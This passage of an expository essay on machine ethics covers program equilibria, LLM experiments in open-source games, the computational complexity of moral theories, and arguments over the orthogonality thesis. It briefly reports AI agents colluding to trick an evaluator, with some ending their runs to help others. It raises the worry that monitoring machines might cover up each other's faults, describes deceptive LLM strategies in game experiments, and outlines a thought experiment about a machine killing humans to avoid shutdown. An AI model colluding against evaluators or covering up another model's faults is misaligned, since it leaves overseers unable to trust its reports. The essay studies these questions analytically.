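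FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could score 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows each program's score against each opponent, including a copy of itself.

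| Program | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Always-defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate, because real agents don't exchange code with perfect reliability and finding the proofs could take an impractical amount of computing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, write that it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

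Simulation is more practical, but two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after nine on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one simulating it copies that choice, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate. Against this program, a program that always defects would get 5 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise, for an expected score of 1.4, so it would do better by cooperating and getting 3.

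### Those who cannot reciprocate

PrudentBot beats FairBot only because it takes advantage of the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate to make the person sicker and spread further, but it almost certainly won't. In a sense it is cooperating, yet nobody thinks the person should repay it by going out and infecting friends.

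The example works because we don't care about viruses, but a newborn baby or a cow can't read a machine's code and respond to it either. Readable code gives a selfish machine a reason to cooperate because defecting would change the other player's response and lower the machine's score from 3 to 1. If the other player can't respond to the code, defecting raises the machine's score from 3 to 5. Most adults can respond in other ways, such as by refusing to trade or by switching the machine off, but these threats would matter less to a very powerful machine.

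Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if we cared about viruses as much as about our friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. A machine that cared about babies would count their welfare as part of its own payoff. It would then look after them because of what it values, whether or not anyone could read its code.

Cooperation between machines can also harm people who aren't part of the agreement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for others. They were cheating, though ending a run to help others may look like loyalty or even self-sacrifice.

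### Language models with open code

Early attempts to play these games with real programs went badly. Glass (whose own experiment comes below) describes a 2013 tournament in which any program could enter and read its opponents' code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs and asked them to predict whether each program would keep cooperating with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. The best model was right about 88% of the time, even with comments removed and revealing class names replaced.

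They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same scores as in our example. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after each match the model could study the opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their scores, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to deceive when it helped.

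Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. The plain score-maximisers took over in a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and lost points when their opponent took their coins. The model was the same throughout, and the code was equally readable, so readable code didn't reliably favour the honest type.

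The experiment also can't show how much readable code contributed to cooperation in the repeated dilemma. Players in a repeated game can punish a defection in the next round, which can sustain cooperation even if players can't read each other's code. The programs soon relied less on reading code and more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player, the recipient, or keeps them all. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's required. Glass paired each of the nine strategies with every other strategy and with itself, in both roles.

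The winning strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it, and scored 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. In this game, receiving one share made up for giving about five, so the result might not hold where sharing requires a greater sacrifice.

Glass also simulated populations and found two outcomes when selection was strong. The unconditional givers died out in about 80% of runs from 2,000 random starting mixtures. One successful strategy punished them by taking from them, because their generosity helped exploiters survive. In the other 20%, the givers survived because a strategy called Chivalry treated every player as that player would treat an unconditional giver. So conditional cooperators can protect those who never retaliate, but Chivalry generally needed a head start over the strategy that punished the givers.

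The result also depended on the bias of the language model acting as judge. When two strategies each share only if the other would, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. Löb's theorem settled this for FairBot, but here the language model picked sharing. A model with different training might have picked taking.

Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of readable code more directly, using formal programs instead of language models. They varied how much each program could learn about its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma. More information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it also made simulated populations cooperate more. This supports the claim that readable code makes cooperation more likely, at least among the kinds of programs they used. Duclaux and colleagues see this as a danger, because machines meant to check each other's work could cooperate by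 covering up each other's faults.

### Would norms form among many machines?

Hiroshi Yamakawa and three co-authors hope that larger societies of AI systems will develop norms that protect people as well. In 2025 they proposed a research programme, Emergent Machine Ethics, to study how ethics could arise from interactions among AI systems, people and hybrids of the two. They doubt people can control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, so they think humanity's survival may depend on whether those systems develop an ethics of living together.

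The programme has three parts. One uses game theory and simulations of learning agents to look for conditions under which cooperative norms are evolutionarily stable, meaning that different norms held by a few agents couldn't spread through the population. Another would have AI systems and people evaluate each other's conduct. The third would have people give the machines initial values and explain the reasons for them, in the hope that machines and people would later influence each other.

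So far, this is only a plan. Yamakawa and his co-authors say that large-scale experiments are still to come. They hope for convergence on such an ethics but don't call it inevitable, and they offer no theorem or experiment showing that it will happen. Showing that such an ethics is evolutionarily stable wouldn't be enough either, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceivers were also stable.

Other experiments give mixed support at best. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played 38 games. Anthropic's models cooperated in 69–72% of their choices in the prisoner's dilemma, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Engineers can copy all of these models exactly, so being copyable can't explain the difference. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason cooperated less in games where everyone benefits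 from a shared fund but each player gains by contributing less. Greater intelligence may therefore not lead to cooperative norms.

Even if a society of machines became kind to people, the cause would be hard to identify, because the programme has people supply the machines' first values. To find out what interaction contributed, researchers would need to start similar societies with different values, including selfish ones, and see whether they ended up with the same norms.

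## Does limited computing power favour some moral theories?

Every real machine has limited time and memory, and some moral theories seem to need much more of both than others. Suppose a robot can perform any of ten acts at each step and wants to find the sequence with the best results. Over 5 steps it has 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences to compare. Over 20 steps it has 10²⁰, which would take about 3,200 years to compare at a billion sequences per second. A robot that only has to avoid forbidden acts needs one check per act against a list, so 20 steps take at most 200 checks.

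A faster computer helps the first robot only a little. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten, so a computer 1,000 times as fast lets the robot look only three steps further ahead in the same time.

Shortcuts can help much more. If the robot's world has only 1,000 possible states, and the results of an act depend only on the current state, the robot can work backward from the last step and store the best act for each state. This takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 calculations instead of 10²⁰. But worlds with people have far more states. Forty people who can each be happy or unhappy give more than a trillion combinations.

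### How hard is each theory?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, looks at the problems that consequentialist, deontological and virtue-based agents have to solve, and sorts them into complexity classes. These classes group problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows as the input gets larger:

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke counts these as tractable.
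- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case.

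| Task | Theory it matters for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of n acts when the outcomes are known | Consequentialism | n checks |
| Pick the best combination of n acts when the outcomes are known | Consequentialism | About 2ⁿ checks |
| Work out the exact probability of an effect in a network of causes | Consequentialism | NP-hard |
| Plan a fixed number of steps ahead with a partial view of the world | Consequentialism | PSPACE-complete |
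| Plan with a partial view and no end date | Consequentialism | Undecidable |
| Look up a stored rule for the situation | Deontology | One step |
| Decide whether some stable set of strategies gives everyone at least a certain payoff | Deontology, if rules must benefit everyone | NP-complete |
| Test whether a statement in a logic of actions and their results can be true | Deontology | EXPTIME-complete |
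| Find the best simple dividing line between good and bad examples when some labels are wrong | Virtue ethics | NP-hard |

Stenseke first simplifies the consequentialist's problem by assuming that an oracle tells the agent how good any outcome would be. Acts that work well separately can still work badly together, so the agent has to ask about combinations. Four acts give 15 combinations, or 64 if order matters. Ten acts give 1,023, or 9,864,100 if order matters.

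Without the oracle, the agent also has to predict what its acts will cause. This is easy if causes form a simple chain, but in a general network even approximating the probabilities well is NP-hard. The problem is harder still when the world keeps changing. In one of Stenseke's examples, the manager of a kindergarten has fewer babysitters than children and has to decide whom to watch. Unwatched children get up to mischief, and the manager's information about them goes out of date. The general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, and so is approximating the best solution.

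A deontologist could avoid all this by storing the right response to every situation and looking it up. But someone would have to work out the responses beforehand, and the machine would have to recognise which situation it is in. A self-driving car can apply "Do not harm others" fairly easily, because for a car the rule mostly means avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways, and may not recognise most of them.

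Rules that an agent must justify to other people take more computation to apply. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule in which the agent checks each act against everyone's preferences. With two acts, five preferences per person and 8 billion people, this takes 80 billion checks. A computer that makes a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, so the main difficulty is finding out what all those people prefer.

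Virtue ethics moves most of the work into training. If a machine has already learned to recognise courage, it may be able to judge a new act almost instantly. Learning theory gives an estimate of how many examples it needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here ε is the highest error rate we will accept, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and |H| is the number of candidate definitions the machine considers. With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% chance of exceeding it, about 370 examples are enough, provided that one of the candidates is exactly right. Finding the right candidate can still take far too long. The machine also needs assumptions about what courageous acts have in common, because without them old cases provide no basis for judging new ones. Those assumptions will usually come from its designers.

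Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that the common view that deontology takes less computation is often "simply false". The best evidence for the common view is a study by Lindner and colleagues (2020), reported by Stenseke, of how hard it is to decide whether a plan is permissible. For two simple deontological principles, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, while for utilitarianism the task is PSPACE-complete. This makes sense because a deontologist can check the plan one act at a time, but a utilitarian has to know whether any other plan would do better.

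So simple rules take little computation to follow if someone else has already justified them and the machine can tell when they apply. That helps in an emergency, but the advantage comes from the rules being ready-made, and a utilitarian can follow such rules too.

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, points out that human minds also seem unable to solve problems that computer scientists consider intractable. If limited computing power favours some moral theory for machines, we should expect it to favour the same theory for people, unless machines have very different amounts of time and memory than people.

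### Which results rest on unproved assumptions?

Stenseke assumes throughout that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe this, but the question was still open in December 2026, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*, a Quanta Magazine article about the recent solution of an algebraic counterpart of the problem.

The NP-hard and NP-complete results in the table establish that a problem is intractable only if P differs from NP. The PSPACE results need a slightly weaker assumption, because PSPACE-complete problems are intractable if P differs from NP and might be intractable even if P equals NP. The EXPTIME and undecidability results hold whether or not P differs from NP. The need for about 2ⁿ checks also holds either way, as long as the agent can learn how good a combination is only by querying the oracle about it.

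A few of the results Stenseke surveys need other assumptions. Finding any stable set of strategies in a two-player game is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, and even a proof that P differs from NP might not show that the task is intractable. Some of the results about learning assume that certain codes are hard to break.

None of the results uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The refutation doesn't put 3-SAT in P, because a running time such as 2 to the power of √n grows more slowly than an exponential one but still outgrows every fixed power of the input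 size n. For an input of size 400, that is about a million steps, compared with 2⁴⁰⁰ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Stenseke describes the running times of intractable problems as exponential or worse, which now looks too pessimistic for 3-SAT and some related problems.

All these results also concern the hardest cases of a problem. A robot choosing among five acts can try all 31 combinations. A machine also may not need the best answer, though Stenseke rightly points out that someone must then decide how far from the best is acceptable, which is itself a moral question.

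### Does the halting problem rule out moral machines?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from a different limit on computing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

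Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from examples. The argument is roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time to act on it.
2. A machine that learns its principles from examples decides by running a program that people can't interpret.
3. Because of the halting problem, no checker can guarantee that this program will always reach a decision.
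4. Therefore, the machine is not a moral agent.

Passamonti illustrates the argument with a military drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has decided to strike an airbase, but civilians then gather near the target, probably as human shields, so it has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it will strike without having decided whether to go ahead.

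The third step doesn't follow from Turing's proof. Turing showed that no single checker works for every program, but we can still prove that many particular programs stop. An engineer could give the drone two seconds to reconsider and have it abort the strike if it hasn't reached an answer. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it is certain to finish computing each one. A language model could in principle go on producing words forever, but developers can limit the length of its answers.

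Passamonti could reply that running out of time is not the same as deciding. But if an officer calls off a strike because she can't make up her mind in time, we don't usually conclude that she isn't a moral agent.

The first step would also exclude people. Passamonti writes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but gives no argument for this. People sometimes freeze in emergencies, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular officer won't. If the brain computes, Turing's result applies to it as much as to the drone. Moor made a similar point about the halting problem. Even if the brain doesn't compute, Passamonti would still have to show that it always reaches a decision.

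Even a successful argument of this kind wouldn't favour one moral theory over another. Passamonti says the limit doesn't come from the ethical framework a machine follows, so a utilitarian drone and a Kantian drone would have the same problem.

### Bounded Morality

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) connect limited computing power to moral theories most directly. They argue that the familiar theories are efficient ways of using limited resources in different circumstances, and don't have to be rival accounts of what is right.

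Their model starts with a network. Each point in it is a person or anything else that matters morally, and each link shows that one can affect another. A welfare function U scores the state of the whole network at a given time, by adding up a score for each point and a score for each link. The true moral value of a course of action is the discounted sum of welfare over all future steps:

M = U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …

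Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states at successive steps, and γ discounts later welfare as it discounts later rewards in reinforcement learning.

No real agent can calculate all of this, so it has to simplify in two ways. Breadth, b, is the number of groups and links that the agent keeps track of. An agent can lower it by treating several people as one group, but then it has to act the same way toward all of them. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. In their simplest model of the costs, an agent with a budget B can afford any combination for which

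αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

α sets how much computation it takes to represent the network, β sets how much it takes to look ahead, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the computation needed rises with the number of steps ahead. Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the computing budget is 1,000. An agent that tracks 10 groups and links can look 99 steps ahead, one that tracks 100 can look 9 steps ahead, and one that tracks 500 can look only one step ahead.

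Moral regret is the true value of the best possible course of action minus the true value of the one the agent chose. An agent makes moral progress if it lowers its expected regret without using more computing power.

Kanwal and colleagues work through an example with five users of an online platform. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and one connects the two pairs. A sanction immediately makes the sanctioned user less polarised, but it also causes resentment, which spreads to others. Welfare is always negative here because it measures polarisation and disagreement, so scores closer to zero are better.

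| Steps ahead | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction the connector as well as the extremists, because this quickly stops extreme views from spreading. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead will also foresee the resentment spreading through the connector's many links, and will sanction only the extremists. The first moderator's regret is about 0.32. A moderator who treats the connector and the extremists as one group has the same regret however far ahead he looks, because he can't sanction the extremists alone.

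This explains well how people with the same values can disagree. The two-step and ten-step moderators both want less polarisation, and they would agree if the two-step moderator looked further ahead.

Kanwal and colleagues then place five moral theories in the same framework:

| Theory | Breadth | Depth | How it chooses | Where it should work well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | High | Moderate | Adds up everyone's welfare | Large groups whose members affect one another only weakly |
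| Deontology | Moderate | Moderate | Excludes forbidden acts, then adds up welfare | Cases of limited scope with tight rules |
| Contractualism | Low | High | Considers whoever would do worst | A few people with serious objections |
| Virtue ethics | Very low | None | Follows trained dispositions | Decisions with no time to think |
| Care ethics, which emphasises relationships | Local | Moderate | Scores the links between people | Small groups whose members depend on one another |

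The entry for virtue ethics resembles stored-value learning, which also avoids simulating the future. The entry for deontology describes saving time by considering fewer options. Kanwal and colleagues fairly call these descriptions caricatures. A bigger problem is that they don't calculate the regret of any of the five theories. Their worked example compares moderators who all try to maximise welfare but differ in depth and grouping. So the claim that each theory is efficient in its own circumstances is plausible but untested.

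Experiments on people give the general idea some support, though the pattern isn't simple. Stenseke describes one in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments, which fits the view that adding up consequences takes more effort. But Kanwal and colleagues cite studies in which mental load made adults focus less on what someone intended and more on what happened.

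### Where does the standard come from?

Kanwal and colleagues say they don't argue for any particular moral values or ethical theory, but they build a welfare function into their model from the start and measure regret as the loss of discounted welfare. In that model, deontology can only be a useful shortcut or a mistake that reduces welfare. A Kantian who refuses to lie isn't trying to estimate total welfare, and wouldn't regret a truthful answer because it lowered the total.

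The discounting is also a moral choice. If γ is 0.9, as in the moderation example, welfare 50 steps from now counts about 0.5% as much as welfare today. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as present people would call that a mistake in the standard itself, however much computing power the agent had.

Reversing the sign of every score in the moderation example shows how little the computing determines. The moderator's goal becomes as much polarisation as possible, while the network, the predictions and the amount of calculation stay the same. The moderator now sanctions nobody at any depth in the table. A malicious moderator can also have high or low regret, and can make "progress" by looking further ahead.

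Some disagreements between the five theories also have nothing to do with computing power. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. A utilitarian prefers the first policy because its total is 21 instead of 15. A contractualist who judges policies by how the worst-off person fares prefers the second, because that person gets 5 instead of 1. Both have considered the same people and made the same predictions, so more computing power wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

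In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and co-authors propose that AI systems should try to act on the agreements that the people affected would reach under the right conditions. Reaching a real agreement takes a lot of time and resources, even for an advanced AI system, so they say the system should approximate it with a set of methods that give up some accuracy to save effort.

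Suppose two teams want the same meeting room and ask an AI assistant to settle it. Following a rule, such as giving the room to whoever booked first, takes the least computation. If one team has an important client waiting, the assistant could use more computation to imagine what the two teams would agree to. If a lot depended on the answer, it could ask them to negotiate. The assistant would need some way to decide how much effort a case deserves, and that decision must itself take little computation.

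Levine had already applied the idea to human psychology with Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024). They suggest that people who add up welfare, or condemn an act in itself, are often using a shortcut to work out what everyone would agree to. Kanwal and colleagues instead treat contractualism as a shortcut to the highest welfare. Both groups start from the fact that thinking takes time and effort, and each adds its own view of what the thinking is for. That fact gives us no reason to prefer one view over the other.

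### A cheap rule can have any content

Limited computing power matters mainly for the decision procedure. Suppose a utilitarian engineer gives a delivery robot the rule "never drive on the pavement", because predicting every pedestrian's movements would take too long. The robot decides by a rule, but the engineer's criterion of rightness is still welfare. If she later installs a faster computer that can predict when driving onto the pavement would save a life, she will add an exception. Someone who thought the rule mattered in itself would keep it unchanged. So we can test whether a machine's rules are shortcuts by giving it more time and information and seeing whether it drops them.

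Limits on computing power also do little to determine what the rules require. A machine can follow "always obey the owner" with as little computation as "never kill", since each takes one check per act if the acts are already labelled correctly. Without the labels, obedience may take less computation, because the machine only has to recognise its owner and understand the order, while to avoid killing anyone it has to predict what its acts will do. Stenseke makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, where "always cooperate" and "always defect" are equally efficient. He also notes that the best way for a machine to avoid harming others might be to do nothing.

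Limited computing power should therefore make machines more likely to use rules or trained habits, whatever their values are. It may also favour rules about things that are easy to detect. Following "never cross the yellow line" takes much less computation than following "never humiliate anyone", so a machine with little time might reliably stay behind the line but still humiliate people.

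## Would any good enough reasoner arrive at the same morality?

A machine with little time may have to follow crude rules, but one that reasons far better than any person might examine its rules and replace the bad ones. If every such machine ended up with the same morality, good reasoning would determine a machine's ethics whatever its makers wanted. The orthogonality thesis is the main argument against this idea.

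### Bostrom's thesis and Hume

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. His thesis is that nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. If so, a brilliant machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

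The thesis owes a lot to David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone may believe that it is raining and that the shop sells umbrellas, but she will buy one only if she wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about right and wrong, and still have no wish to do what is right.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom explains how the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some beliefs might motivate action, but a strong enough desire could override them. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

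Bostrom also defines intelligence narrowly, as roughly the skill of predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be superb at planning, which is all the thesis requires. To refute it, a critic therefore has to show that a machine with bad goals would be worse at predicting or planning, not just that its goals are unreasonable.

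### A planner that accepts any goal

The simplest argument for the thesis starts from a hypothetical planner that predicts the results of every plan open to it, scores those results by some rule, and picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose a Texas county asks the planner what to do with an empty field. The planner predicts that a clinic would treat 3,000 patients a year, a ranch would add 400 goats, and a factory would make 50 million paperclips. It picks the clinic if its rule counts patients, the ranch if the rule counts goats, and the factory if the rule counts paperclips. A programmer can switch between these rules by changing one line, and the predictions and the number of steps stay the same. If the planner later learns that the field floods every spring, this will help with all three goals.

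In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly restricted version of the thesis because he thinks the original, taken literally, is false. A machine that wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any machine that had it. Aside from such goals, he argues, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal.

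Armstrong's first example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximises whatever reward signal its designer supplies. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking a similar agent with unlimited resources to design the best real machine for some goal. If the agent could succeed, such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that even this agent would fail for some goal, which is hard to believe of a goal involving goats.

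People pursue odd goals intelligently when they have a reason to. Armstrong points out that a man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and that the gun doesn't change his intelligence. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would also have to work out which plan makes the most.

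Armstrong also argues from the possibility of an oracle, a highly intelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine with any goal they liked. The ordinary machine would query the oracle about the results of each plan and choose the plan that best served its goal, so the pair would be a highly intelligent agent with that goal. A critic could reply that a wise oracle would refuse to help with an evil plan. But the oracle would still be able to make the prediction, so the critic would have to explain why nobody could build an equally skilled machine that answered.

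### Possible, but how likely?

These arguments show that agents of a certain kind are possible. Yudkowsky stresses that the thesis is about whether "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given goal, and that it needn't hold for every design. So it refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent machine will value people, and likewise the claim that every such machine will be a utilitarian. (Hooker and Kim avoid the problem by refusing to call a machine autonomous unless its reasons pass their test.)

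The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict what most intelligent machines will value, and it would still be true if 99 out of every 100 were kind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the claim that bad goals are possible, then rely on the much stronger claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. The criticism is fair when someone cites the thesis as evidence that a machine will probably be hostile.

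Some designs can favor particular goals. Yudkowsky gives the example of a version of AIXI with limited computing time, whose goals can only concern its own inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to rework it to pursue a goal in the outside world, such as making diamonds.

Yudkowsky also defends a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, in which building an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal need be no harder than pursuing the goal. This is closer to a claim about which ethics is easiest to build into a machine, but it assumes a designer who understands intelligence well enough to write the goal in directly. Developers today train networks and then have to find out what goals the networks ended up pursuing. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a machine the goal we want would be easy in practice.

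Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. The machines might all converge on a few goals, or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers with immoral goals would try everything they could to stop their machines becoming moral, and all of them would have to fail. He finds the second possibility more plausible, though it might not be good for people. According to Yudkowsky, the researcher Paul Christiano thinks that only some goals may stay stable in powerful machines that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

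### Thinking about goals

The planner in the field example never evaluates its scoring rule. Suppose it could, and that it considers replacing "make paperclips" with "treat patients". Its only standard for judging the change is its present rule. It predicts 50 million paperclips a year if it keeps that rule and none if it switches, so it keeps the rule. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Yudkowsky compares it to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, which he would refuse because he doesn't want people to die.

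There are exceptions. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, to get better deals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a more powerful machine that kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The kidnapper will destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses, but will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys, so the maximiser obeys. But a kidnapper could use the same threat to make the maximiser care about goats, so cases like this don't favour moral goals.

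Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this picture of a machine stuck with its goal depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The usual argument that AI could wipe us out assumes that superintelligent machines may escape our control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to given ends. Each premise may be true in its own sense, but the argument works only if both are true in the same sense.

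They illustrate this with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++, whose goal is to win at Go. In the standard story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing against a child can see that the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win. If the machine can reason beyond the game about killing its opponents, it is unclear why it would stop before asking whether winning matters.

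Häggström replies that a machine that cares only about Go could ask whether anything matters more than winning, but would answer no. He distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent, for example, is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. To the Go machine, "better" means "leads to more wins", so the statement that something matters more than winning is false too.

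This works for a planner with a fixed scoring rule, but Häggström extends it to machines in general too easily. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. If a final goal is by definition one that survives reflection, then reflection can't change it, but the machines we build may not have goals of that kind. People don't obviously have them. Häggström suggests that our openness to new goals comes from confusion about what we want, while Müller and Cannon count it as part of our intelligence.

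Müller and Cannon allow that reflection might not make a machine friendly. They mention that the machine might conclude that human extinction would be ethically best, a view they don't advocate but say has some arguments in its favour.

### Learning a goal by reasoning about it

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, comes closest to arguing that good reasoning leads to human-friendly values. His argument runs roughly as follows:

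1. Most goals are too complex to program in advance. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because people and paper have all been turned into clips.
2. A superintelligent machine would therefore have to learn what its goal is.
3. Learning needs a standard of correctness. The standard can't be another goal, or that would be the real final goal. It can be coherence, which means making the machine's beliefs and aims fit together.
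4. A coherent agent treats the aims of its future selves as its own.
5. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant.
6. The same holds looking backward, so the machine will see its human designers as its predecessors and try to carry on their aims.
7. Its designers' aims are bound up with other people's in the same way. The machine will therefore look for a goal that fits everyone's aims together, which is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

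The fourth step draws on the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's example. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she is barely a single agent.

Learning a goal can make a machine less dangerous even without the later steps. Suppose a machine assigns a 70% probability to the view that only usable paperclips count and 30% to the view that any bent wire counts. One plan makes 100 usable clips, and another makes 300 useless pieces of bent wire. The first plan is worth 100 on either view. The second has an expected value of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 300 = 90, so the machine makes usable clips. But its designers have to decide what counts as evidence about the goal. If they choose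 the factory's profits rather than what people want, the machine will learn a different goal. Petersen admits that it is a mystery how to specify this standard.

The sixth step is the weakest. A machine can know that people made it for a purpose without sharing that purpose. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, but people who understand this still use contraception, and we don't think they are incoherent. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim at as much suffering as possible. Petersen hopes that facts about copying and identity would rule this out for machines, but Caligula could accept that there is no sharp line between himself and his victims and still torture them.

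Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He makes an exception for goals simple enough to write down exactly, such as making copies of one precisely specified paperclip. With a goal like that, he says, we "would still be in serious trouble".

### Would knowing what is right be enough?

Moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, can argue that a superintelligent machine would discover them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* points out that a machine couldn't take over the world without knowing calculus. A machine that can discover mathematical facts, which aren't part of the natural world, could presumably discover moral facts too.

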